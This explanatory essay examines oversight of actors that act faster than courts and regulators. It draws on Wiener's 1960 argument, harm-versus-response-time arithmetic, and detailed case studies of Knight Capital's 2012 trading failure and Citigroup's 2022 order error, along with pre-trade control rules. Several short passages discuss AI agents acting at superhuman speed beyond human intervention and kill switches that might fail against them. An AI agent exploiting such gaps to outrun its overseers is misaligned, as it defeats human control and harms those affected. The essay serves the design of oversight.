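# Oversight of actors that move faster than courts, regulators and supervisors

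## Why an actor's speed matters to those who oversee it

Oversight means watching what a person, a company or a machine does, stopping it when it causes harm, and holding someone responsible afterwards. Courts, regulators, managers and network security teams all do this, and all of them take time. The delay matters less when both sides are people, because the person being overseen also takes time to act. An embezzler, for example, has to sleep, fill in forms and wait for the bank to open.

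Some actors no longer have that handicap. High-frequency trading programs place and cancel orders within thousandths or millionths of a second. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as any system that uses AI to choose and take actions towards a goal "without a human approving each action". The problem can also arise without extreme speed or clever software. A faulty trading program at the broker Knight Capital did its damage in 45 minutes in 2012, and depositors with phones brought down Silicon Valley Bank within two days in 2023. In both cases, the people responsible for preventing the harm had the authority to act but very little time to use it.

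### Wiener's argument of 1960

The worry is older than any of these systems. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised it in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published a version the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the assumption that, because nothing comes out of a machine that its makers did not put in, people can always step in and change its course.

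Wiener argued that even if people could in principle understand everything a machine does, they might need longer to understand it than the machine needs to do it. Their criticism then "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". The best working example at the time was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

Wiener held that a stop button is not enough, because the person beside it has to know when to press it. He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the body sends no reliable signal of where the limbs are, so the patient falls over. A driver who sees the wall too late has the same problem, as does the owner of an automated bottle factory who goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is the more instructive case, since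 nothing in it happens quickly. Its owner fails because news of the glut arrives more slowly than the bottles pile up. Wiener argued that this kind of trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales have to work together, whichever is faster.

Wiener therefore concluded that if a machine's action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete, they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. He offered illustrations but no measurements, and the learning machines of his day played board games. The argument still holds well enough, because it depends only on the order in which things happen. But it applies only when the overseer's information comes too late and the action can't be undone. If either condition fails, a slow overseer can still put things right.

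### The steps of oversight and the time they take

An overseer has six tasks: detect that something is wrong, identify its source, decide on a response, intervene, repair the damage and punish whoever is responsible. The order can vary. A firm may shut everything down first and look for the cause later.

Detection alone can take a firm weeks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. In 2025 the median intruder was inside a network for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before, and in 48% of the investigations the first evidence came from outside the firm. Firms sometimes cannot identify the source at all. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, while many firms delete their activity logs after 90, so the record of how the intruder got in was gone by the time the firm looked.

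Deciding and intervening are harder to time, but organisations often leave it unclear who may do either. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a survey by the audit firm Schellman in which 42% of organisations gave authority over AI to a single role, typically the chief information officer. That person often had no power to halt a system. A second survey it cites found 82% confidence among organisations that they could govern their AI agents, although they actively monitored only 47.1% of those they had deployed.

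Courts wait for somebody to file a case. A judge can then issue an emergency order in days or even hours, but a full hearing takes longer. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026) gives the median times for federal civil cases in the year to June 2026. Regulators have to investigate before they file, and then they wait for the same courts. In one extreme case, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first went to court over Stanford International Bank, a Ponzi scheme, in 2009, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The final judgment came in the SEC's 2025 fiscal year. It made up $14.9 billion of the $17.9 billion in monetary relief the SEC obtained that year, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026).

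| What the clock measures | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One group of intruders handing access to another (median, 2025) | 22 seconds | Kutscher |
| Firm: break-in to detection (median, 2025) | 14 days | Kutscher |
| Firm: break-in to detection, espionage cases (median, 2025) | 122 days | Kutscher |
| Federal court: filing to end of a civil case (median) | 6.9 months | U.S. Courts |
| Federal court: filing to civil trial (median) | 33.7 months | U.S. Courts |
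| SEC: filing to final judgment in the Stanford case | More than 15 years | Debevoise |

These times are measured from different starting points, so adding them up would be a mistake. The 6.9-month median also makes the courts look faster than they are, since it includes all the cases that end without a trial. A year earlier, the same median was 22.5 months. These problems matter little, though, because the gap between the first row and the rest is so wide.

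After the hand-off between intruders in the first row, a person may still be in time to prevent theft or sabotage, because the hand-off is an early stage of an attack and the damage may be hours away. In 2022 the median hand-off took more than eight hours, long enough for an alert employee to act on the first warning. Kutscher explains that it became so short because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. *Governing at Machine Speed* treats windows this short as closed to human governance altogether. It is right that nobody can notice, evaluate, escalate and act within the 27 seconds in which the security firm CrowdStrike saw an intruder move from one machine to another, but the whole attack may last longer.

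### Two ways for harm to grow

Only the first four steps determine how much harm an actor does, because the harm continues until an intervention takes effect. Add up the time they take and call the sum the total response time, *T*. If the actor does harm at a steady rate *r*, the total harm *H* is

*H* = *r* × *T*

Suppose a hypothetical billing program overcharges a company's customers by $2,000 a minute. The staff need 30 minutes to notice, 15 to find the faulty program, 10 to agree to shut it down and 5 to do it, so *T* is 60 minutes and the harm is $120,000. Each minute saved at any step reduces the harm by $2,000. An alarm that goes off at the first wrong charge would eliminate the 30 minutes of detection, reducing *T* to 30 minutes and the harm to $60,000.

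Other harms spread, as when every infected computer infects more. If the number affected starts at *N*₀ and doubles every *d* minutes, then by the time the overseer has responded it is

*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*T*/*d*)

Suppose the same staff, again taking 60 minutes to respond, face a malicious program that starts on one computer and doubles its reach every 5 minutes. In 60 minutes it doubles 12 times and reaches 4,096 computers. With the alarm, the staff respond in 30 minutes, so the program doubles only six times and reaches 64. Halving the response time cut the steady harm by half, but it cuts the spreading harm by more than 98%, because *T* is now in the exponent. Half of the 4,096 computers are infected in the last five minutes, while somebody is carrying out a decision the staff have already made.

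By the same arithmetic, a faster actor does more harm before the overseer responds. If the billing error happens at twice the rate, the harm doubles to $240,000. If the number of computers infected by the malicious program doubles every two and a half minutes instead of every five, it doubles 24 times in an hour and reaches almost 17 million.

No company has that many computers, and real spread stops when it runs out of targets. In a firm with 3,000 computers, the original program would reach the last one shortly before the 58th minute if the doubling held to the end. Cutting the response time from three days to one would then save nothing, because all the harm is done within the first hour. A slow overseer can therefore spend a lot on getting faster without reducing the harm, while one that already responds almost as fast as the program spreads can prevent much more of it by acting a few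 minutes sooner.

### Speed as a form of unequal power

People live alongside others who could hurt them because they expect someone to step in, or at least to set things right. That expectation assumes the enforcer will arrive in time to make a difference. Locke (1689), in the *Second Treatise of Government*, considered what happens when the enforcer cannot. Someone whom a thief has already robbed of everything must go to law and may not harm the thief, but may kill a robber who attacks to take only a horse or a coat. Locke's reasons are that "the aggressor allows not time to appeal to our common judge" and that the victim may lose a life, which no court can restore. Once the force is over, the ordinary remedies of law apply again. Locke's two reasons are nearly the same as the two conditions Wiener gave some 270 years later.

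In "Laws and Morals", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart named rough equality between people as one of the plain facts on which law depends. He argued that nobody is so much stronger or cleverer than the rest as to dominate them unaided "for more than a short period", so everybody has a reason to accept mutual restraint. Hart was discussing strength and intellect, not speed, but his argument assumes that nobody can do decisive damage in a short period. An actor that can empty an account or wipe a company's records in seconds can do such damage without dominating anyone for longer.

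A fast actor can evade oversight without being stronger in any other respect. In a discussion of British regulation, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) points out that AI agents could carry out malicious activities at superhuman speed and scale even if they were no better than people at any one of those activities. A security team with more skill, more money and the law on its side still cannot stop a mediocre intruder who finishes before the team responds.

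Speed is only partly comparable to power, because the advantage it gives is temporary. A fast trading firm with an office and a bank balance must still answer to a court later, and the prospect of a penalty may restrain it in advance, as deterrence theory holds. Enforcers can also become faster. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers AI agents that would detect and penalise even the most minor breaches of the law, which human enforcers have never had the capacity to do. This might let enforcers keep up with offenders, but whoever controlled the agents would hold unprecedented legal power.

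### Control before, during and after an action

An overseer who cannot respond quickly enough can try to exercise control at a different time. Control before an action means a check that can block it. The response time is effectively zero for anything the check catches, but someone must have described the harmful action in advance, and every harmless action must also pass through the check. Control during an action means halting or correcting it midway, which can prevent only the harm still to come. Review after an action is complete means investigating, correcting or punishing it. Reviewers usually know far more than anyone did at the time, but they can no longer prevent the action.

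How much an overseer can safely leave until after an action depends on whether its effects can be undone, by whom, and for how long. The company in the billing example can refund its customers weeks later, so most of the $120,000 loss is temporary, but nobody can recall a stolen password file. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that reviewing AI agents' irreversible actions afterwards is not enough, and that deployers need ways to intervene in real time, such as having the agent request confirmation before a high-impact step. Organisations have a reason to require fewer of these requests if each one holds up the whole task, so the paper recommends letting the agent continue with any work that does not depend on the step awaiting confirmation.

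An opponent can also take away a victim's ability to undo damage. Ransomware gangs lock up a victim's data and demand payment. A well-prepared firm used to be able to restore everything from its backups, but Kutscher reports that in 2025 the gangs systematically attacked the backups too. A firm that had counted on repairing the damage afterwards then had to pay or rebuild.

The other way to make up for slowness is pre-commitment, which means fixing a rule beforehand that takes effect without a new decision when its condition is met. This moves the time for deciding out of *T* in the formulas. Locke's right of self-defence works in much this way, since the law gives permission in advance, the victim acts at once, and a judge can examine the matter later. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for automated network defence. An accountable person sets out which actions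 the software may take at machine speed, such as cutting an infected computer off from the network, and allows only those that the organisation can reverse within a tolerable time. Audit follows. Any other action needs approval or is unavailable to the software. Blycha and colleagues would go further and write legal rules in a form that software can check at the moment of each act, though they list empirical validation among their open questions.

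Neither device is a complete answer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that familiar tools such as rollbacks and kill switches, which stop an automated system or cut off its access at once, might fail with AI agents that meet novel situations or take irreversible steps. Pre-commitment has a different problem, which Wiener would have recognised. A rule that takes effect without a fresh decision is itself a fast mechanism, and the people who write it have to get its purpose right before they know the circumstances. If a hospital's network cuts off any computer that suddenly sends out large amounts of data, it will stop a thief in seconds, but it may also stop the nightly transfer of patient records to the backup site.

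## Knight Capital's 45 minutes and the regulator's response

Knight Capital Americas, a broker in Jersey City, carried out about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold millions of shares that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Senior staff could see the unwanted shares accumulating and had the authority to disconnect the system, but the system kept trading for 45 minutes. The most detailed account is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the regulator's case against the firm. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

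### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

Knight sent many of its customers' orders to the exchanges through a program called SMARS, which split each customer order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and no exchange had that many on offer, SMARS might send out child orders for 100 shares at a time. It had to count the shares it had already bought so that it would stop at 1,000.

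An old function of SMARS, called Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where other software could still switch it on. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have sent child orders without limit if switched on, but nothing switched it on for seven years.

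In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to start a new programme for individual investors' orders on 1 August. Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker that determined which function handled an order. Once the old code was removed, "yes" would select only the new function. From 27 July Knight copied the new code to the eight SMARS servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

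When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information did not reach SMARS.

Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is almost 19,000 trades per customer order, and about 1,500 trades a second overall. The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so a check on the size of each order would probably have missed the error, which was in the number of orders.

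Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. In 74 others it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought. Its trading had also moved prices against it. In 37 stocks Knight did more than half of all the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, gives the example of Wizzard Software, which rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before. Knight had bought shares at inflated prices and then had to sell them.

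### Warnings and responses inside the firm

The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began sending emails to a group of Knight staff. The 97 emails named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Some customers' orders for early trading had already run into the fault. If anyone had followed up the emails, Knight might have fixed the eighth server before losing any money. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. The wording can't have helped either, because it said only that a function Knight had retired nine years earlier was switched off.

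Once trading began, senior staff noticed a large volume of shares building up in an internal account called the 33 Account. They were using a monitor called PMON, which displayed positions only after trades had taken place and could not block orders. It raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also lagged in heavy trading, and its figures that morning were wrong.

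The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the account to any control that could stop orders. Knight took on an average of about $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have ended the episode within seconds, even if trading started more slowly. Knight knew how to build such a stop, because one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their loss limits.

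Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced found in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that trading in all NYSE stocks was 12% above the recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. Exchange officials telephoned Knight at about 9:35, and then several more times, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). Knight's traders and supervisors could not tell them where the problem was. The 33 Account held positions from several sources, which made the unwanted ones hard to trace, and staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*.

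During the search, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made things much worse. Those servers still held Power Peg, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so all eight servers could now make the error that only one had been making. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that trading volume peaked at 9:58, almost half an hour after the opening, which would fit a fault that had spread from one server to the rest. In the formula *H* = *r* × *T*, Knight's staff raised the rate of harm, *r*, while trying to shorten the time, *T*.

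Even so, reverting to the earlier software was a normal thing to try. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), the web engineer John Allspaw asks whether anyone should be surprised that a team whose new software seems to be misbehaving goes back to the last version that worked. The mistake was to experiment on a system that was still connected to the market. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that the firm's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

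Without that guidance, the staff looked for the cause first, although they did not need to know it to stop the trading. Their hesitation is understandable, because disconnecting a broker's system abandons customers' orders, and whoever does it needlessly will have to explain it afterwards. But SMARS accounted for only about 1% of US share trading, compared with 10% for the whole firm, so Knight could probably have switched it off and kept most of its business running.

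### The response from outside

The exchange reviewed trades in 140 stocks the same day (KCUR, 2012) but cancelled trades in only six, so Knight had to keep nearly everything it had bought. On 2 August the firm put its loss at $440 million. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) reports that this was more than the firm's revenue in the previous quarter, $289 million. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the unwanted shares at a discount.

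SEC chair Mary Schapiro issued a statement on Friday 3 August. In the extract in CMS's *SEC* (2012), she called the event "unacceptable" but added that automatic halts in individual stocks had limited its impact, and that existing rules already required brokers who trade by computer to check their systems. She also told her staff to convene a roundtable, which met in October, and to speed up work on a new rule about the reliability of exchanges' systems. The SEC published the final rule, *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014), 28 months after the failure. The version proposed in 2013 would not have applied to brokers in general, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

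Knight could not wait for any of this, because customers and trading partners were losing confidence in it. Knight Capital Group (2012), the parent company, acknowledged that the resulting shortage of cash would have threatened its ability to continue. On 6 August, six investors led by the investment bank Jefferies paid $400 million for stock that they could convert into 267 million ordinary shares, or 73% of the company. They paid about $1.50 a share, compared with a price of $10.33 on the day before the failure. One of the six, the high-speed trading firm Getco, took over Knight in July 2013 in a deal worth $1.4 billion, according to McCrank's *KCG paid chief executive Coleman $10.4 million for 2013*. The combined company was named KCG Holdings.

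On 16 October 2013, the SEC censured Knight, imposed a $12 million penalty and ordered the firm to hire an independent consultant. It acted under the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that can block an order before it reaches the market. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under that rule.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per minute | $460 million ÷ 45 minutes | $10.2 million |
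| Delay from the failure to the order | 1 August 2012 to 16 October 2013 | 441 days, or 14½ months |
| Penalty as a share of the loss | $12 million ÷ $460 million | 2.6% |
| Penalty expressed as trading time | $12 million ÷ $10.2 million per minute | About 70 seconds |

The average loss per minute is only a rough guide to what each delay cost, because trading was slower at the start and Knight incurred part of the loss later, when it got rid of the shares. If Knight had disconnected SMARS when the exchange first telephoned, five minutes after the opening, it would have lost about $50 million at that rate, and probably less.

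### Whether a faster review would have helped

The SEC's enforcement action against Knight Capital came 14 months after the failure. The delay was not unusual by the standards of American law, since federal civil cases that go to trial typically take more than twice as long to get there. But it was about 14,000 times as long as the failure, and by then Knight no longer existed as an independent company.

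Even an SEC investigation that finished the same afternoon would not have reduced Knight's loss on 1 August, because the trading had stopped by about 10:15. A faster investigation could only have helped to prevent a later failure, at Knight or elsewhere.

Knight had already had a chance to learn from a failure. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used test data for a weekend exercise and then mistakenly kept using it to generate prices on Monday morning. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by limiting that system to market hours, changing one control and adding an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, it never considered more broadly whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The review came promptly, nine months before the disaster, and the reviewers had full access to the evidence, but it failed because it was too narrow.

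Allspaw argues that the SEC's order compares what Knight did with what the rules required, as a regulator should, but does not explain the accident or help engineers prevent another. For instance, the order does not cover why the technician believed that all eight servers had the new code, or whether staff received similar emails every day and had learned to ignore them. Electronic trading had only the SEC, whereas American aviation has one agency to regulate airlines and another to investigate accidents.

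This criticism is fair, and it matters more than the date on the order. Other brokers could learn the outline of what had happened within two weeks, when Bloomberg News reported that dormant software had been reactivated. They had to wait until October 2013 for the details about the emails, the monitor and the removal of the good code, which are probably the most useful part for anyone running a similar system. An independent investigator could perhaps have published those details earlier, without first having to establish that Knight had broken a rule. Nobody can say whether other brokers would have acted on them.

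### Whether a sound rule was already in force

One could instead blame the firm. The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with its main requirements from July 2011, more than a year before Knight's losses in August 2012. The rule required controls to prevent orders that would exceed preset limits for the firm as a whole, or that looked like duplicates. Either control should have stopped Power Peg early if it had worked on the orders leaving SMARS.

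Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they were good enough. But it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate required under the rule. By mistake, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, which the SEC also treated as a violation. A correctly worded certificate would have been no more useful, because the reviews behind it had left out SMARS.

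The finance professor Jayanth Varma objects to the order in jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, written four days after it was issued. In Varma's view, the two worst mistakes were leaving Power Peg on the servers in 2003 and failing to retest it in 2005, both well before the rule existed. Varma considers the missed server less serious and suspects that the SEC padded its case with other failings because a $12 million fine for one uncopied file would have looked awkward. Varma also finds it absurd to demand checks inside SMARS when the programs that fed it had already checked the orders, which would be like requiring every part of a website to ask for the password again.

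The dates are right, but they do not excuse Knight. The rule required brokers to have a barrier in place in 2012 that would hold when their software failed, even if the error dated from 2005. The comparison with passwords does not work either, because a password stays the same as it passes through a website, whereas SMARS turned 212 orders into millions. The earlier checks had examined 212 good orders, so only a check on what SMARS sent out could have caught the problem.

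Some observers have also blamed the authorities for frequent rule changes, but this is a weak explanation of the failure. Gandel's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012) notes that the NYSE had already changed its trading rules 35 times that year, and that the SEC had approved the new programme only about a month before it started. Brokers constantly had to update their software, and each update could miss a server. However, the exchange had published the details the previous October, Knight had tested the system successfully, and its rivals do not appear to have had similar trouble on the day.

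Allspaw's warning about hindsight is more persuasive. A second technician could have overlooked the missing code too, however obvious it looks afterwards, and companies get far more automated warnings than anyone can read. Allspaw adds that engineers usually set limits only for dangers they have imagined or already met. These points count against the SEC's findings about the technician and the emails. They count much less against its finding about the 33 Account, because Knight had imagined that danger and chosen a limit of $2 million, but hadn't connected the limit to anything.

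The second explanation is therefore much closer to the truth than the first, but the market access rule, though in force as law, could not itself block an order. It becomes a pre-commitment rule only when a broker builds the limit into its software. Until then, it is an instruction that a firm may misunderstand or carry out badly. The main safeguards against this were the firm's own annual review and its chief executive's signature. Exchanges sometimes enforced the rule. WilmerHale lists a case that Nasdaq settled with Jefferies in December 2011, eight months before Jefferies led Knight's rescue. But such enforcement can catch a missing control before an accident only if someone checks for it.

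### What the order added to the firm's own loss

Knight began fixing its problems long before the SEC's order. McCrank's *Knight hires IBM to review August trading glitch* reports that on 27 August 2012, less than four weeks after the failure, IBM began reviewing how the firm developed its software. Knight also created the post of chief risk officer and looked for a new head of technology.

The order required such repairs and put them under outside supervision. The consultant had to examine how Knight installed new software, how its routers worked, how it responded to incidents and whether firm-wide limits could automatically block orders. Knight could propose alternatives to the recommendations, but the consultant had the final say. The firm could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC's consent, and the consultant could do no other business with Knight for two years afterwards. A second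 inspection was due within 180 days of the consultant certifying that the new controls were adequate. These terms were considerably stricter than a review by a company that Knight had chosen itself, and they dealt directly with the unconnected limit. The case also showed other brokers that the SEC would enforce the rule.

The $12 million fine added very little to Knight's losses. Its shares had already lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and Wagner reports a loss of $764.3 million for the quarter. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K* puts the year's revenue from market making, its main trading business, at $60.9 million, down from $704.5 million in 2011. The risk of losses on this scale had not led Knight to install a working limit, so the threat of a fine equal to 70 seconds of its trading losses was very unlikely to. Knight had misjudged the risk, and a larger penalty does little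 to correct that kind of mistake.

Knight was unusual, however, in bearing so much of the cost itself. Some other investors got worse prices because of its trades, but others got better ones, and Knight maintained that none of its customers lost money. A firm whose software mainly harms other people suffers no such loss, so deterring it depends far more on the penalty.

The penalty was paid mostly by people who had not owned Knight when it failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) describes the payer as Knight's successor. By then the rescue had given new investors almost three-quarters of the old company, and the merger had added Getco's owners.

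## Limits checked before an order reaches the market

The market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires American brokers to have pre-trade controls, which are checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. Knight broke this rule in 2012. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) illustrates the need for these controls. If trading software malfunctioned and placed 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send out 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

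Some brokers at the time ran no checks on part of their trading. They let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, which was faster because the orders skipped the broker's systems. The broker was legally responsible for these trades but might not know about them. The rule ended this practice, which was known as "naked" access.

### What the rule requires

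Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* reproduces the text. A broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to reject an order that:

- would take the customer, or the broker itself, over a preset limit on credit or capital
- has an unreasonable price or size, alone or together with other orders over a short period
- looks like a duplicate
- breaks a requirement that applies before an order goes out, such as a trading halt, or involves a security that the customer may not trade.

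The rule contains no numbers. Each broker chooses its own limits, because the SEC thought that no single set would suit every business.

The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's assurance that it has its own checks is not enough. The one exception is that a broker may assign some of the regulatory checks, under a written contract, to a customer that is also a broker and knows the end client better. The first broker remains responsible for those checks, and it may never assign the price, size and capital checks.

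Each year, the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the broker has completed its yearly review of them.

These checks were inexpensive. The SEC estimated that they would initially cost 1,375 brokers $114.4 million in total, or about $83,000 each, and about the same every year. Knight lost four times the industry's initial cost in one morning.

### An oversized order meets the checks

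Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 2,000 shares at $50, but its trader types 2,000,000. The order is worth $100 million instead of $100,000. The broker's software confirms that the trader has permission to use the system and that the fund may buy the stock. The order passes the price check because $50 is close to the current market price of $49.98. But it exceeds the broker's maximum order size of 50,000 shares, so the software rejects it before it reaches the exchange.

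A software fault that sends the same order repeatedly is harder to catch. Suppose the trader types the right number and the fund's software is meant to split the order into two orders of 1,000 shares each, but a fault makes it send 2,000 of these smaller orders. Each is worth $50,000 and looks ordinary, so it passes the price and size checks. The duplicate check may flag the repetition, but brokers warned the SEC that this check is difficult to set because customers often have good reasons to send similar orders one after another. The SEC replied that brokers should take each customer's usual trading pattern into account.

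If the duplicate check also fails, the credit limit still applies. Suppose the fund has $5 million of its limit left. The broker lets through 100 orders and refuses the 101st. At 1,000 orders a second, the fund reaches its limit in a tenth of a second.

In the formula *H* = *r* × *T*, an alarm reduces only the response time *T*, whereas the credit limit caps the harm *H* itself. If the faulty program ran ten times as fast, it would reach the $5 million limit sooner but could not exceed it.

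The ceiling works only if the broker counts orders as they go out. One commenter asked the SEC to let brokers count completed trades instead, but a fast program could then send many more orders before the first trades were counted. The SEC refused, but it accepted that counting every order in full exaggerates the risk of strategies that cancel most of their orders. It let brokers apply a discount based on a tested model.

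### Kill switches, and the rules in Europe and the futures markets

The European Union's requirements, which have applied since January 2018 under the MiFID II directive, are more specific. A firm that trades by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of its orders, the number of messages it sends and how often a strategy can repeat itself. When a strategy reaches its repetition limit, the system shuts down until a designated person turns it back on, which is the kind of check that Knight's Power Peg needed. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds. If the controls block an order that the firm still wants to send, risk staff must verify it and a designated person must authorise it.

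European firms must also have a kill switch that can cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every venue. The American rule does not require one. A kill switch is a weaker safeguard than a limit because somebody has to decide to use it and it cannot cancel a trade that has already happened. But it also works against errors that nobody foresaw.

In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, proposed a rule called Regulation Automated Trading that prescribed controls for traders, brokers and exchanges. The rule would also have made some trading firms register and let the agency inspect their source code without a subpoena, which the industry fiercely opposed. In 2020 the CFTC dropped the proposal and adopted three broad principles for exchanges instead. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruption from electronic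 trading, must put all electronic orders through pre-trade controls, and must promptly report significant disruptions to the agency.

Broad principles do not go out of date when the technology changes, and a control at the exchange covers every order it receives, even if the sender is careless. But an exchange sees only those orders, so it cannot take into account what a trader is doing elsewhere. It also has a commercial reason to avoid tight limits, which could annoy its largest customers.

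### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

More detailed rules do not guarantee better controls. Britain kept the EU's approach after leaving the Union, and that approach applied to Citigroup Global Markets, the American bank's London broker. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, one of the firm's traders wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the dollar value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of orders worth $444 billion.

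The account in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, makes it possible to follow the basket through the firm's controls.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader meant to sell | not stated | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked in the order-entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
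| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The controls and the trader's cancellation together stopped more than 99% of the basket, but Citigroup still sold 24 times as much as it intended. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

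The order-entry system had "hard" blocks, which a trader could not override, and "soft" blocks, which a trader could. The hard blocks limited each order to $2 billion, but none limited the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on total value since May 2013, but the firm never extended it to London. According to the FCA, that block would have cancelled the entire basket.

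The soft blocks produced a single pop-up with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode them without reading the rest. Most people would probably have done the same with a list that long. One of the soft blocks concerned the total, but a data feed was down that morning, so the warning showed only that the system could not find the value. The missing feed had also corrupted the field the trader used to check the size of the trade. The field multiplied 58 million units by −1 instead of by the index price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. The trader has less of an excuse for clicking "OK" on the last screen, which correctly showed the remaining total as about $196 billion.

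Once selling began, the trading system was supposed to suspend any stock whose price had moved too far. The firm had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since. At 15% the control suspended only eight orders.

Human monitoring also failed. The usual monitoring team was on leave and had handed over to another desk. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders and passed none of them on. It was busy phoning colleagues and reading newswires to find out why the market had dropped. Another team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. That team sent an email at 9:31, 20 minutes after the selling had stopped.

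The trader noticed the problem at 9:07, when a screen showed an unexpected and fast-growing position. Cancelling the orders took several attempts over three and a half minutes. At the average rate of about $100 million a minute, Citigroup sold another $350 million or so in that time. The ability to cancel everything at once is of limited use if it takes repeated attempts.

Apart from the blocks, the trader's choice of an algorithm that spreads its orders over the whole day helped most, though nobody had designed it as a safeguard. Those 14 minutes would have been far more expensive with an algorithm that sold as fast as it could.

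Citigroup repaired the gaps within 11 days. It gave London a $4 billion limit on the total value of a basket, cut the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price threshold to 5%. The new basket limit is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so a basket ten times too large could still pass it. Catching smaller mistakes like that depends on the other limits and on somebody reading the warnings.

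The regulators took two years to impose the fines. Both notices are dated 17 May 2024 and were announced on 22 May. The fines totalled £61,646,200, with £27,766,200 from the FCA and £33,880,000 from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), according to Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch*. Each fine included a 30% discount for settling. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

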